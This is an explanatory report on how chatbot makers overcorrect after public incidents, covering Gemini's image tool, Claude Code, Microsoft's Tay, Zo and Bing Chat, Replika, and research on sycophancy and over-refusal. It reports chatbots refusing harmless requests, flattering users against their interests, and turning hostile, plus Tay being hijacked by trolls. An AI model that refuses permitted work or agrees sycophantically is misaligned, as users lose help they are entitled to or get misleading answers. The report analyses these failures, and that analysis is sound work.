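# Overcorrection and oscillation in changes to chatbot behavior after public incidents

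## What counts as an overcorrection, and how is a chatbot's behavior changed?

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot a tool for making pictures of people. Google had tuned the tool so that requests for football players or someone walking a dog would return people of more than one ethnicity (Michigan Public, 2024). The tool also put people of color into historical scenes where, according to AP, they did not belong. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped it from drawing people.

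Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all run on large language models, programs that have learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it. Their makers adjust them all the time, sometimes after an *incident*, a publicized failure of a chatbot already in use, to which its maker responds. An *overcorrection* is a change that is aimed at one failure but causes the opposite failure. *Oscillation* means two or more successive corrections that push the same trait in opposite directions. A company can overcorrect once and make no further change, and a trait can oscillate without any overcorrection if the company changes its mind about what it wants.

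### Four tests

Almost any complaint that follows a fix can look like a result of the fix. A claim of overcorrection therefore needs support on four points:

1. The chatbot had a known failure.
2. The company made a change aimed at that failure.
3. The chatbot then showed the opposite failure.
4. There is evidence, beyond the order of events, that the change caused it.

The evidence for what caused Gemini's mistake came from Google. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, admitted that the feature had missed the mark. He wrote, in a passage that The Decoder (2024) reprinted, that the tuning to show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a ...". This is decent evidence because Google knows what it changed, but it is weaker than an experiment.

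Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, provides a smaller case with clearer dates. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, some users complained in early 2026 that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On March 4 the company lowered the default effort from high to medium. Users then complained that the tool had become less intelligent, and on April 7 Anthropic raised the default again. Anthropic's internal tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort, so it is fairly clear that the March change caused the later complaints. Because Anthropic changed the same setting in opposite directions within five weeks, this also counts as a short oscillation.

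Other outcomes resemble overcorrection and are not. One is an unrelated side effect. On April 16 Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, because a new model was wordy. Coding quality fell. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time, with a broader set of tests than they had used before the launch, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop. They took the line out on April 20. The causal evidence here is good, but the opposite of wordiness is curtness, and worse code is something else. (One could argue that worse code is what curtness amounts to in a programming tool. At that point the label matters less than the measurement.)

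A fix can also be too weak. If users still complain of flattery after an update meant to reduce it, they are reporting the original failure, not an overcorrection.

A change in which users are complaining is harder to distinguish from an overcorrection. When a chatbot turns from brisk to chatty, users who liked it brisk start to complain and those who wanted it chattier stop, and a change back reverses this. Complaints can therefore alternate even if every change was modest. Identifying a real swing requires comparing the same measure, or the same users, before and after a change.

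Outsiders often cannot tell why a change was made. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, the blogger Breunig (2026) compared the instructions for two successive Claude models and found that Anthropic had deleted a passage telling Claude not to encourage people to keep talking to it. Breunig could only guess at the reason. The passage may have made conversations end abruptly, in which case deleting it repaired an overcorrection, or it may have reduced how much people used Claude.

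### The means of changing behavior

The quickest change is an edit to the system prompt, the instructions that the company places before every conversation. It requires no retraining. For example, Anthropic has published two system prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5, one from October 2025 and another from January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). When OpenAI wanted to tone down a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours (OpenAI, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

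This kind of edit affects conversations on every subject in the company's own apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that it does not affect the API, which other developers' software uses to call the model. The company can undo the edit by deleting the line.

The breadth is also a weakness, because a sentence written to address one failure applies everywhere. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 discouraged bullet points in most kinds of writing without giving a reason. Breunig partly blames this rule for the model's dense paragraphs of short, clipped points, which were essentially lists without the formatting. Anthropic relaxed the rule for Fable 5.1. This looks like a small overcorrection, though the causal link rests on one reader's comparison of two prompts.

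Many such lines are stopgaps. Breunig (2025) noticed that Anthropic had dropped all of Claude 3.7's "hot-fixes" from Claude 4's prompt. Claude 4 still counted the R's in "strawberry" correctly, and Breunig inferred that Anthropic had trained the old mistakes away.

Prompt rewriting alters the user's request before it reaches the model that answers. Google's Imagen image models came with a rewriter, a language model that added detail to requests to get better pictures. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes it as on by default for several versions. Customers could switch it off, but they could see the rewritten text only if their own request had fewer than 30 words. A company can adjust or remove a rewriter without changing the image model, so this method is nearly as fast and reversible as editing a system prompt, but it affects only the requests that pass through the rewriter. One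 drawback is that people judge the picture against the words they typed, although the model worked from different words.

Companies can also add filters and limits around a model. A blunt limit, such as Google's pause on pictures of people, takes effect at once, while a filter that picks out particular conversations takes longer to build. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a router that sent the parts of conversations showing acute distress to slower reasoning models, and from October 2025 to a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant. A filter applies to everything that matches its rule, which usually includes some harmless cases. A filter or limit is easy to remove, but the model behind it has not changed, so the original failure returns unless the company has dealt with it in some other way.

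Post-training changes the model itself. It follows the initial learning from text and turns the result into an assistant. OpenAI describes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal responses that people or existing models have written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a rating, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings come from reward signals, and there are several of them: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, whether users like it. OpenAI gives no formula, but in the simplest version the total score of a response *y* to a prompt *x* would be a weighted sum:

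R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Each *r* is one signal and each *w* is the weight the company gives it. The weights affect which response scores highest only through their relative size. Adding a new signal therefore reduces the influence of the old ones even if their weights stay the same, and OpenAI believes this is partly why its GPT-4o update failed.

Post-training is slower than the means above. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The effect appears wherever the new version is used, which may include the API, and it can spread to subjects that none of the training examples covered. It is also hard to undo, because there is no line to delete. Each update bundles many adjustments, so a company that regrets one of them must either train again or roll back to the previous version and lose the rest of the update. A rollback can be quick. In June 2025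 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model within a week of releasing it, after the company's monitoring tools detected a rise in flagged content. The version was supposed to improve the length of responses.

Replacing the model is the slowest and most sweeping step, because every trait can change at once, including those nobody had complained about. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date, but did not change access through the API. When it retired the GPT-5.1 models in March, users' existing conversations with them continued automatically on newer models. A company can reverse this step only while it keeps the old model available.

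Companies often use several of these methods at once, which makes the cause of a problem hard to find. Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 had three causes: the lower effort setting, the limit on length, and a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. Each affected different users on different dates, and Anthropic found that together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

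### What a written specification adds

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its document, the Model Spec, in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it helps readers tell a bug from an intended feature, gives staff a shared vocabulary, and gives testers a list of behaviors to check. A specification also helps in judging an overcorrection, because a chatbot can only be too cold or too warm relative to some intended point, and the specification records what the company intended.

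Publishing OpenAI's Model Spec changes a model's behavior only when the company builds the text into training examples, reward signals or system prompts. OpenAI calls the spec "an interface, not an implementation" and wrote it mainly for people to read. Even then, training may lag behind the text, which usually describes behavior up to three months ahead. Training may also accidentally contradict the text, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. The spec already discouraged sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests, when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o.

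Chan warns in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that a company under public pressure might revise its specification without changing the model. In 2025, outsiders had little means of noticing this. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote in *SpecEval* that they knew of no systematic audit of whether models follow their makers' published guidelines.

OpenAI has since released its own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Using 596 short prompts and an automated grader, Guo and Wolfe found that GPT-4o complied with the spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and the later GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. They advise against relying on the absolute figures, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases come up. A single compliance rate can also hide overcorrection, because it combines errors in opposite directions and can stay the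 same while a model shifts from one to the other.

### Two kinds of error

A chatbot that must decide whether to contradict its user can go wrong in two ways.

| | The user is right | The user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The model agrees** | Correct | Error: sycophancy |
| **The model objects** | Error: stubbornness | Correct |

Other traits can also go wrong in two opposite directions. A model can refuse a harmless request or grant a harmful one. An image tool can show too narrow a range of football players or too wide a range of people in a historical scene, and anyone who tested Gemini only on football players would have missed the second problem.

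A test made up entirely of mistaken users would give full marks to a model that objects to everything. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had language models argue over trivia questions and used the arguments to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to keep its answers when challenged. The training raised the rate at which it kept a correct answer under challenge from 27.1% to 54.7%. But its acceptance of valid corrections dropped from 59.2% to 19.4%, and its overall accuracy fell from 43.2% to 37.1%. A test with only mistaken challengers would have shown performance doubling. This is an overcorrection on all four tests, and the comparison of one model with and without the training leaves little doubt that the training caused it. The overcorrection was avoidable, since a version trained on a balance of mistaken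 challenges and valid corrections scored about 60% on each.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a hesitant user suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned to disagree with false claims accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these suggestions, while models that were instead told to think step by step accepted 60.9% to 75.2%. The test did not include models with neither the fine-tuning nor the instruction, so it is uncertain how much the fine-tuning reduced acceptance of correct suggestions.

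In recent models, too, resistance to users' opinions comes with resistance to good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave several models suggested answers, half of them right and half wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. It therefore resisted good evidence nearly as much as bare opinion. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. System prompts against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt either kind of suggestion, although the prompts mentioned only the user.

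Shapira and colleagues also qualify the idea of a user being "right". A model cannot look up the truth while it answers, so they judge a change of answer by the support available at the time. This can give a different result from judging it by the truth, because credible evidence is sometimes misleading and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tests for stubbornness and sycophancy on the same questions. The test starts with a question that the model answers correctly, then adds a user who insists on a wrong answer and a passage that supports a third one. The passage is deliberately counterfactual, and the model's task is to follow it. Repeating the original answer counts as stubbornness, and giving the user's answer counts as sycophancy.

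## What happened when companies answered early incidents with restrictions?

Microsoft ran into both kinds of error years before researchers built tests for them. In March 2016 it released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Within a day some users had organized to make it post racist abuse. Tay learned from the messages people sent it and had a "repeat after me" function that let anyone dictate a tweet, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), an apology published two days after the launch, says the company had filtered and stress-tested the chatbot but overlooked this attack. It adds that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users.

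### Zo

Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, that December. Fortune (2016) noted that the company seemed to be taking precautions against a repeat of Tay. BuzzFeed News later reported that Microsoft had programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion.

A writer for Quartz chatted with Zo on and off for more than a year, until July 2018. Zo responded sympathetically to "I get bullied sometimes", but when the writer added "for being Muslim", it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a remark about a song played at a bar mitzvah but responded casually to a mention of church on Sunday. If the user persisted, Zo left the conversation.

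The messages about bullying differed only in the mention of being Muslim, so it is fairly certain that a rule about religion caused the cold reply. There is less evidence that Microsoft wrote the rule because of Tay. The company told Quartz only that it used "checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation, and it would not explain the bar mitzvah case. However, nearly all the blocked subjects matched the themes of the trolls who had attacked Tay. Zo therefore meets all four tests for an overcorrection, though the finding on the last test rests partly on inference. The swing was in Microsoft's policy across two separate products.

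The rule also missed answers it should have blocked. In 2017 Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent", and Microsoft said it had acted to stop such answers. The filter let this through but turned away a bullied Muslim user, so it was bad at telling the two situations apart. Making it stricter or looser would only have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other. Shortly after Quartz asked for comment, Microsoft softened a few of the triggers. Zo then tried to change the subject when someone mentioned Jews or Arabs, but still left the conversation eventually.

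### Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Some conversations turned hostile or strangely intimate. Bing compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and told a New York Times columnist "You're not happily married", according to The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023).

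Microsoft described the first week of testing in a February 15 post, *The new Bing & Edge*. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not designed. Microsoft suspected that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. At that point the company was considering a tool for starting a conversation over.

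Two days later, Microsoft limited sessions to five turns, each made up of one question and one reply, after which users had to clear the conversation and start again. It justified the cap with usage data: the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure doesn't help much in judging how many conversations the cap would cut short, because five turns make only ten messages and Microsoft did not publish the share of conversations that had between ten and 50.

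Many users immediately asked for longer chats. In its next post, *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft raised the cap slightly and promised to raise it further. Endicott's *Everything new for Bing* and Neowin (2023) reported later increases, which were announced in release notes and executives' tweets.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
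| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| Early March | 10 | 120 | Endicott |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 | Neowin |
| After a test in mid-March | 20 | 200 | Neowin |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | Neowin |

Microsoft's first cap on conversation length was a third of the length at which it had seen trouble. By the end of March, the cap exceeded that length. Microsoft had been changing the chatbot daily in the meantime, so the later caps applied to a different system from the one that had caused the trouble.

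The caps alone do not show an overcorrection. They certainly cut harmless conversations short, but that was a side effect of the restriction, not a swing from hostility to its opposite. Loosening the caps was not much of a change of mind either, since Microsoft had said on the first day that it would look at expanding them.

Bing's refusals may have been an overcorrection. *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that Bing was declining questions it would have answered a week earlier, such as technical ones about how it worked. In The Star's article, the reporter had a friendly exchange with Bing, which offered the follow-up question "How do you feel about being a search engine?" When she clicked on it, Bing ended the conversation.

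Microsoft more or less conceded that it had restricted Bing too much. An update on February 28 significantly reduced cases where Bing "refuses to reply for no apparent reason", as the executive in charge put it (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat AI v96 Live*, 2023). Microsoft's release notes from a few days later describe fixes to behaviors that had "unnecessarily constrained responses" or made Bing seem defensive. Search Engine Roundtable reported that another update, in April, was meant to reduce refusals to write code and the number of chats that Bing ended early.

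After Microsoft made changes to fix a known failure in Bing, the chatbot showed something close to the opposite failure. The changes were probably the cause, but Microsoft never said which one had produced the refusals, and some refusals may have been there from the start. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on its safety measures, mentions classifiers that could withhold a reply or divert the user to another topic. Such a filter would explain why the word "feelings" ended a cheerful conversation, though an added instruction to the model would explain it equally well.

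### Replika

Replika is an app that gives each user an artificial companion. In 2021, some users complained that their companions made sexual advances even after being told to stop. Some reviewers wrote that this happened even though they had said they were underage, according to Motherboard. The company meanwhile advertised "spicy selfies" as part of its paid version. On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors (Pollina and Coulter, 2023, *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*).

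At about the same time, Replika removed erotic roleplay for everyone. Its companions now answered sexual messages with "Let's do something we're both comfortable with."

Tong (2023) interviewed grieving Replika users in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* One of them, Travis Butterworth, had "married" his companion in the app and called her "a shell of her former self". Another said the company had in effect lobotomized his. According to Motherboard, the change set off mental health crises in some users, and attachment to chatbots has since become a research subject. About 250,000 of Replika's two million users paid for a subscription, which cost $69.99 a year and let them make the companion a romantic partner.

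Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive, told Tong that neither the Italian order nor investors had prompted the removal. She said that she wanted to set safety standards and that the company had never promised adult content. Replika's former head of AI contradicted part of this, saying that the company had put more emphasis on sexual content once it saw that this sold subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that. Only the timing of the removal suggests that the regulator prompted it.

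On March 24 Kuyda partly gave way. Anyone who had joined before February 1 could switch back to the old version, while newer users would eventually get a separate app for romance instead. She wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to return people's partners "exactly the way they were". She said in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* that only a "low single-digit percent" of those eligible had switched back. That figure is weak evidence that few people cared, because she gave it the day after announcing the option, when many users may not have heard of it.

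Replika is hard to classify. The causal link is weak for Bing but strong here, because the filter plainly caused the rejections. But the company meant to end sexual roleplay, so a chatbot that declined it was working as intended. The unintended effect was that companions seemed to lose their personalities, which Kuyda acknowledged was a common theme in users' accounts. The company fully reversed the restriction for earlier users in about seven weeks but kept it for everyone who joined later.

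### Over-refusal

The Tay, Bing and Replika cases each involved a particular scandal or regulator. In 2023 a more general complaint spread about *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In the standard example, a programmer asks how to "kill" a process (stop a running program) and the chatbot refuses. Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 drew much of the criticism.

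Meta had warned in its 2023 paper on Llama 2 that the safety tuning might go too far, and it reported the kind of experiment that is missing from the Microsoft and Replika cases. Meta trained versions of the model with increasing amounts of safety data and counted how often each refused a harmless request. The versions refused at most 0.05% of ordinary requests. For 210 requests that looked dangerous but were safe, the refusal rate rose from 15% to 27% as the safety data increased. This is good evidence that training against harmful answers caused refusals of harmless ones, although the training was not a response to any single public incident.

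Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a test that uses safe questions containing alarming words. Llama 2 refused more than a third of these questions outright with its original system prompt, and fewer without it. In August 2023, Meta advised developers to stop using that prompt by default because its broad instructions to be careful led to false refusals. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it said changes in post-training had further reduced false refusals by a substantial amount, but it gave no rate in its announcement.

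When it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic admitted that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily because they did not understand the context. In its tests, all three Claude 3 models refused harmless prompts much less often than Claude 2.1. These results do not establish that Claude 2.1's refusals came from a correction to an earlier failure, and Anthropic's explanation suggests that the model was poor at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

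Unnecessary refusals have become less common since then, but they still occur. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer of them than its predecessor, which means that the predecessor still made many, even after two generations of fixes since Claude 2.1. Users later complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant was too cautious.

### Why blunt limits are quick and costly

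Zo and Llama 2 overcorrected to the point of refusing harmless requests, and Bing probably did too. The companies later eased Bing's turn caps for users generally and Replika's filter for only some users.

Companies could impose the restrictions quickly because counting to five or matching a list of words takes very little judgment. Recognizing that a conversation is going wrong requires understanding context, and the companies had no ready way to do that. Quartz gives the example of "We're all Jews here" and "They're all Jews here", which differ by one word and can be hard even for people to judge. Kuyda made a similar point about Replika, according to The Decoder. She thought a chatbot that was both unfiltered and safe for everyone might be possible someday, but her company could not yet build one.

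The cost to legitimate users follows from how rare the failures are. Suppose that a share *p* of the conversations that a rule stops would really have gone wrong. For each of those, the rule also stops (1 − *p*)/*p* harmless ones. If one long conversation in a hundred turned hostile, a cap on all long conversations would interrupt 99 harmless ones for every hostile one it prevented. (The 1% is only an illustration. Microsoft wrote of "a handful of cases", so the true ratio was probably worse.)

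A company can write a narrower rule only if it has the information to distinguish between cases, which it may not have collected. To block erotic roleplay only for children, Replika needed to check users' ages. The Italian authority found that it had no way of doing so until February 2, 2023, according to the European Data Protection Board's *AI*, a notice of the €5 million fine that followed. Without age checks, Replika could keep the feature from minors immediately only by removing it for everyone.

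## Why did Gemini's correction for biased images produce false history?

Gemini's false historical images began with Google's attempt to correct an older failure of image generators, which tended to draw professionals as white men. Google had less of an excuse than Replika, which could not tell which of its users were children, because requests to Gemini often included the information needed to avoid the error, such as a year or the name of an army.

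### The earlier bias

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, measured this in OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator. They asked each for portraits of people in 146 professions. Because they did not want to assign a race or gender to fictional people, they also generated reference pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and used software to sort these into 24 groups by appearance. They then matched each portrait of a professional to the group it most resembled. About 40% of the portraits matched a single group, which came mostly from prompts for white men.

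In professions where women hold about 47% of US jobs, groups associated with women accounted for 32% of the pictures from the older Stable Diffusion and 6% of those from DALL-E 2. In the fifth of professions with the most Black workers, where Black people average 22% of the workforce, groups associated with Black people accounted for 17% of the older Stable Diffusion's pictures and 4.5% of DALL-E 2's.

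Part of DALL-E 2's skew came from an earlier fix. Luccioni and colleagues note that OpenAI filtered explicit images out of the training data and found that the filtering amplified bias. Women appear disproportionately in the sexual images that such filters remove, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

OpenAI announced a remedy for biased images on July 18, 2022 (Offert and Phan, 2022, *A Sign That Spells*). It applied when a request described a person, such as "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, the remedy made users 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

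The announcement did not explain the technique, but users worked it out with unfinished prompts. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) recounts that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a person holding "a sign that says", and DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". The system had apparently added the word to the end of his request. A spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI added a race and gender to such requests, with weights based on the world's population.

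Offert and Phan objected that OpenAI had changed users' prompts instead of fixing the model. It is also unclear how well the change worked. When Luccioni and colleagues ran their tests in 2023, after the change, DALL-E 2 still did worst of the three models. They could not tell whether OpenAI was adding words to their prompts. Even if it was, their result is compatible with the twelvefold increase, because 12 times a very low rate can still be low.

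OpenAI used prompt rewriting again for DALL-E 3 in October 2023, after the people in trial users' pictures had turned out mostly white, young and female. OpenAI warned in the system card that rewriting could change what a request meant. Early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human features to nonhuman things. This warning was public four months before Google launched its own tool.

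### February 2024

Gemini began drawing people at the start of February, using Google's Imagen 2 image model. According to 9to5Google, the post that first drew attention to the problem showed requests for Australian, American, British and German women, all of which produced women with darker skin. Jack Krawczyk, a product director at Google, pointed out that this was not incorrect, since such women exist.

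The historical pictures were harder to defend. Users who asked for German soldiers from the Second World War got images of Black men and Asian women in Nazi uniform, Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reported. Others got images of Black founding fathers and a female pope, according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024).

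Gemini was also refusing requests for pictures of white people. It would produce a "glamour shot" of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but not of a white one. When reporters asked for a picture of a white person, it replied that the request reinforced "harmful stereotypes", according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Engadget asked for popes through the ages and got people of color, then asked for historically accurate popes and got no picture. A user who tried to correct an inaccurate picture could therefore be refused.

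Google admitted the problem on Wednesday, February 21, paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people on Thursday and published Raghavan's explanation on Friday. The following Monday, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, said the feature would return within weeks (Reuters, *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks*, 2024).

Google admitted that Gemini made these mistakes, but how often it made them is unknown. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI-testing organization Humane Intelligence, asked in Fast Company Middle East whether the viral examples were cherry-picked, and said that only a large test across many prompts could show whether the model was biased.

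### Variety without exceptions

The first of Raghavan's two causes was that the tuning for variety made no exceptions. Suppose an app adds an instruction to vary ethnicity whenever a request for a person does not name one:

1. One user types "a doctor" and another types "a German soldier in 1943".
2. The app checks whether the requests name an ethnicity. Neither does.
3. The app adds "of varied ethnicities" to both.
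4. The image model follows the instruction both times.

The doctors become more realistic and the soldiers less so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the image model draws white people 90% of the time without the instruction and 50% of the time with it. If half of the doctors in the user's country are white, the error for doctors falls from 40 percentage points to zero. If practically all the soldiers were white, the error for soldiers rises from 10 points to 50. Weakening the instruction reduces the error for soldiers but increases it by the same amount for doctors. The app needs another check between the second and third steps, to see whether the rest of the request already implies the people's ethnicity. "German soldier" and "1943" do so without mentioning it.

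Google confirmed the tuning and the missing exception, but not that the tuning worked by adding words to requests. The evidence for that comes from outsiders. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that about two weeks before the pause, Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, posted a prompt that made Gemini reveal the text it submitted when generating a picture. He saw that the text explicitly mentioned different ethnicities. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* likewise describes the chatbot as reworking each request before passing it to Imagen 2. A chatbot can misreport its own instructions, so this evidence is weaker than a statement from Google. But OpenAI had been adding words to requests since 2022, and added words would explain the pictures, so the inference is probably right.

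### Growing caution

The other cause was that Gemini had, in Raghavan's words, become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. Llama 2 and Claude 2.1 had shown the same over-refusal. Raghavan did not explain what had made Gemini more cautious, or over what period.

Gemini seems to have learned to treat requests for white people in particular as suspect, though Google wrote that it had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group. Caution alone does not explain the refusals, because a model that was cautious about ethnicity in general would also have refused to depict the Chinese couple.

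Fox's reporters encountered Gemini's refusals before the pause, and Raghavan listed them among the reasons for it, so the refusals did not begin as a response to the scandal. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), a paper on measuring diversity in generated images, instead attributes the excessive filtering to Google's efforts to recalibrate the system after the false historical pictures, which would make the refusals a second overcorrection. Google may have tightened the filters further that week.

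### Was Google reacting to earlier scandals?

Raghavan's post only partly supports the usual account, which is that Google feared another embarrassment over racial bias and went too far the other way. The past "traps" he lists are violent images, sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. He says Gemini was meant to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world.

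Better evidence that Google knew about the bias comes from *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced the first Imagen. The paper reported that the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes, and gave this as one reason for not releasing it. Krawczyk also said during the controversy, in a statement VentureBeat printed in full, that Google designs its image tools to reflect its users worldwide and takes "representation and bias seriously".

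Fear of a scandal is harder to document. In 2015 a software engineer revealed that Google Photos labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's Ethical AI team and co-wrote *Stable Bias*, argued in Time that after this incident Google could easily foresee that a bias toward white people would be a public-relations disaster, but could not as easily foresee the need to handle historical requests. She knows the company well, but Google fired her before it built Gemini, and she presents much of her account as a guess. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* also treats avoiding bad publicity as a motive. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told the newsletter that the staff responsible probably lacked the resources to do the job properly in the time available, which would explain the missing exception even if Google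 did not fear a scandal.

Gemini's case meets the four criteria for an overcorrection because Google knew of the bias beforehand. No one has shown that a particular public incident prompted the tuning.

### What diversity instructions do to accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu et al., 2024) tested the suspected mechanism directly. It used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion because Google had paused Gemini's generation of images of people.

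The test has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each is a prompt for a picture of the faces of a group that took part in a historical event. A language model used Wikipedia passages to label who had taken part. Two people checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct. Software then classified the faces in the generated pictures into seven racial groups.

The researchers ran each request with and without an instruction to diversify, which they worded in two ways. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other raised the possibility that people of any race could hold the role. In another version, a language model read relevant Wikipedia passages and added the facts to the request. The table below shows the results for race in DALL-E 3. The first column of figures is the average share of the seven groups that a picture correctly included or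 left out, for which random guessing would score 50%. The second converts the study's measure of excess diversity into a number of groups.

| Request | Groups correct | Groups too many per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "Irrespective of race" | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, with facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

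Accuracy fell by about eight points with either instruction. The rest of the request stayed the same, so the instruction must have caused the drop. The drop in Stable Diffusion was three to five points. Pictures from DALL-E 3 already showed too many groups without any instruction, perhaps partly because OpenAI rewrote the requests or because the software misclassified some faces.

The instructions made the pictures more diverse in 54.7% of the race cases. Accuracy fell in about two thirds of those cases, but not in the rest.

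Adding the facts more than made up for the loss, so the instruction to diversify did not have to reduce accuracy. Telling the language model to think step by step was less reliable. In some cases its reasoning correctly established that only men had taken part in an event and then went on to plan how to include women anyway. (One limit of the study is that every case was historical. It does not show whether a system with the added facts would still draw a varied set of doctors.)

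Other companies' products had similar problems. Baum and Villasenor (2024) mention in *Rendering misrepresentation* that users caught Meta's image generator drawing racially diverse founding fathers. They also found that DALL-E 3's rewriting of prompts depended on small differences in wording. It typically turned "a group of rich people" into "a diverse group", but added nothing similar to "rich people". When they asked for "a successful person" 20 times, they got 20 people who appeared to be young white men. The same product could therefore add diversity that a user had not asked for in response to one prompt and leave the original stereotype in place for another.

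### The return of people

The pause lasted six months, not the few weeks Hassabis had mentioned. On August 28, 2024, Google announced that Gemini would again draw people, using a newer model called Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers writing in English. Google still didn't allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals or any depiction of minors. It mentioned technical improvements and better tests but did not explain what now determined when Gemini varied the people it drew.

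By 2026, at least one of Google's models was again producing mostly white people when the prompt didn't specify race. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 1,600 pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from four phrases that specify nothing about a person, such as "a human being" and "someone". Software classified 95.9% of the faces as white and none as Black or Asian. It also classified 93.7% as women.

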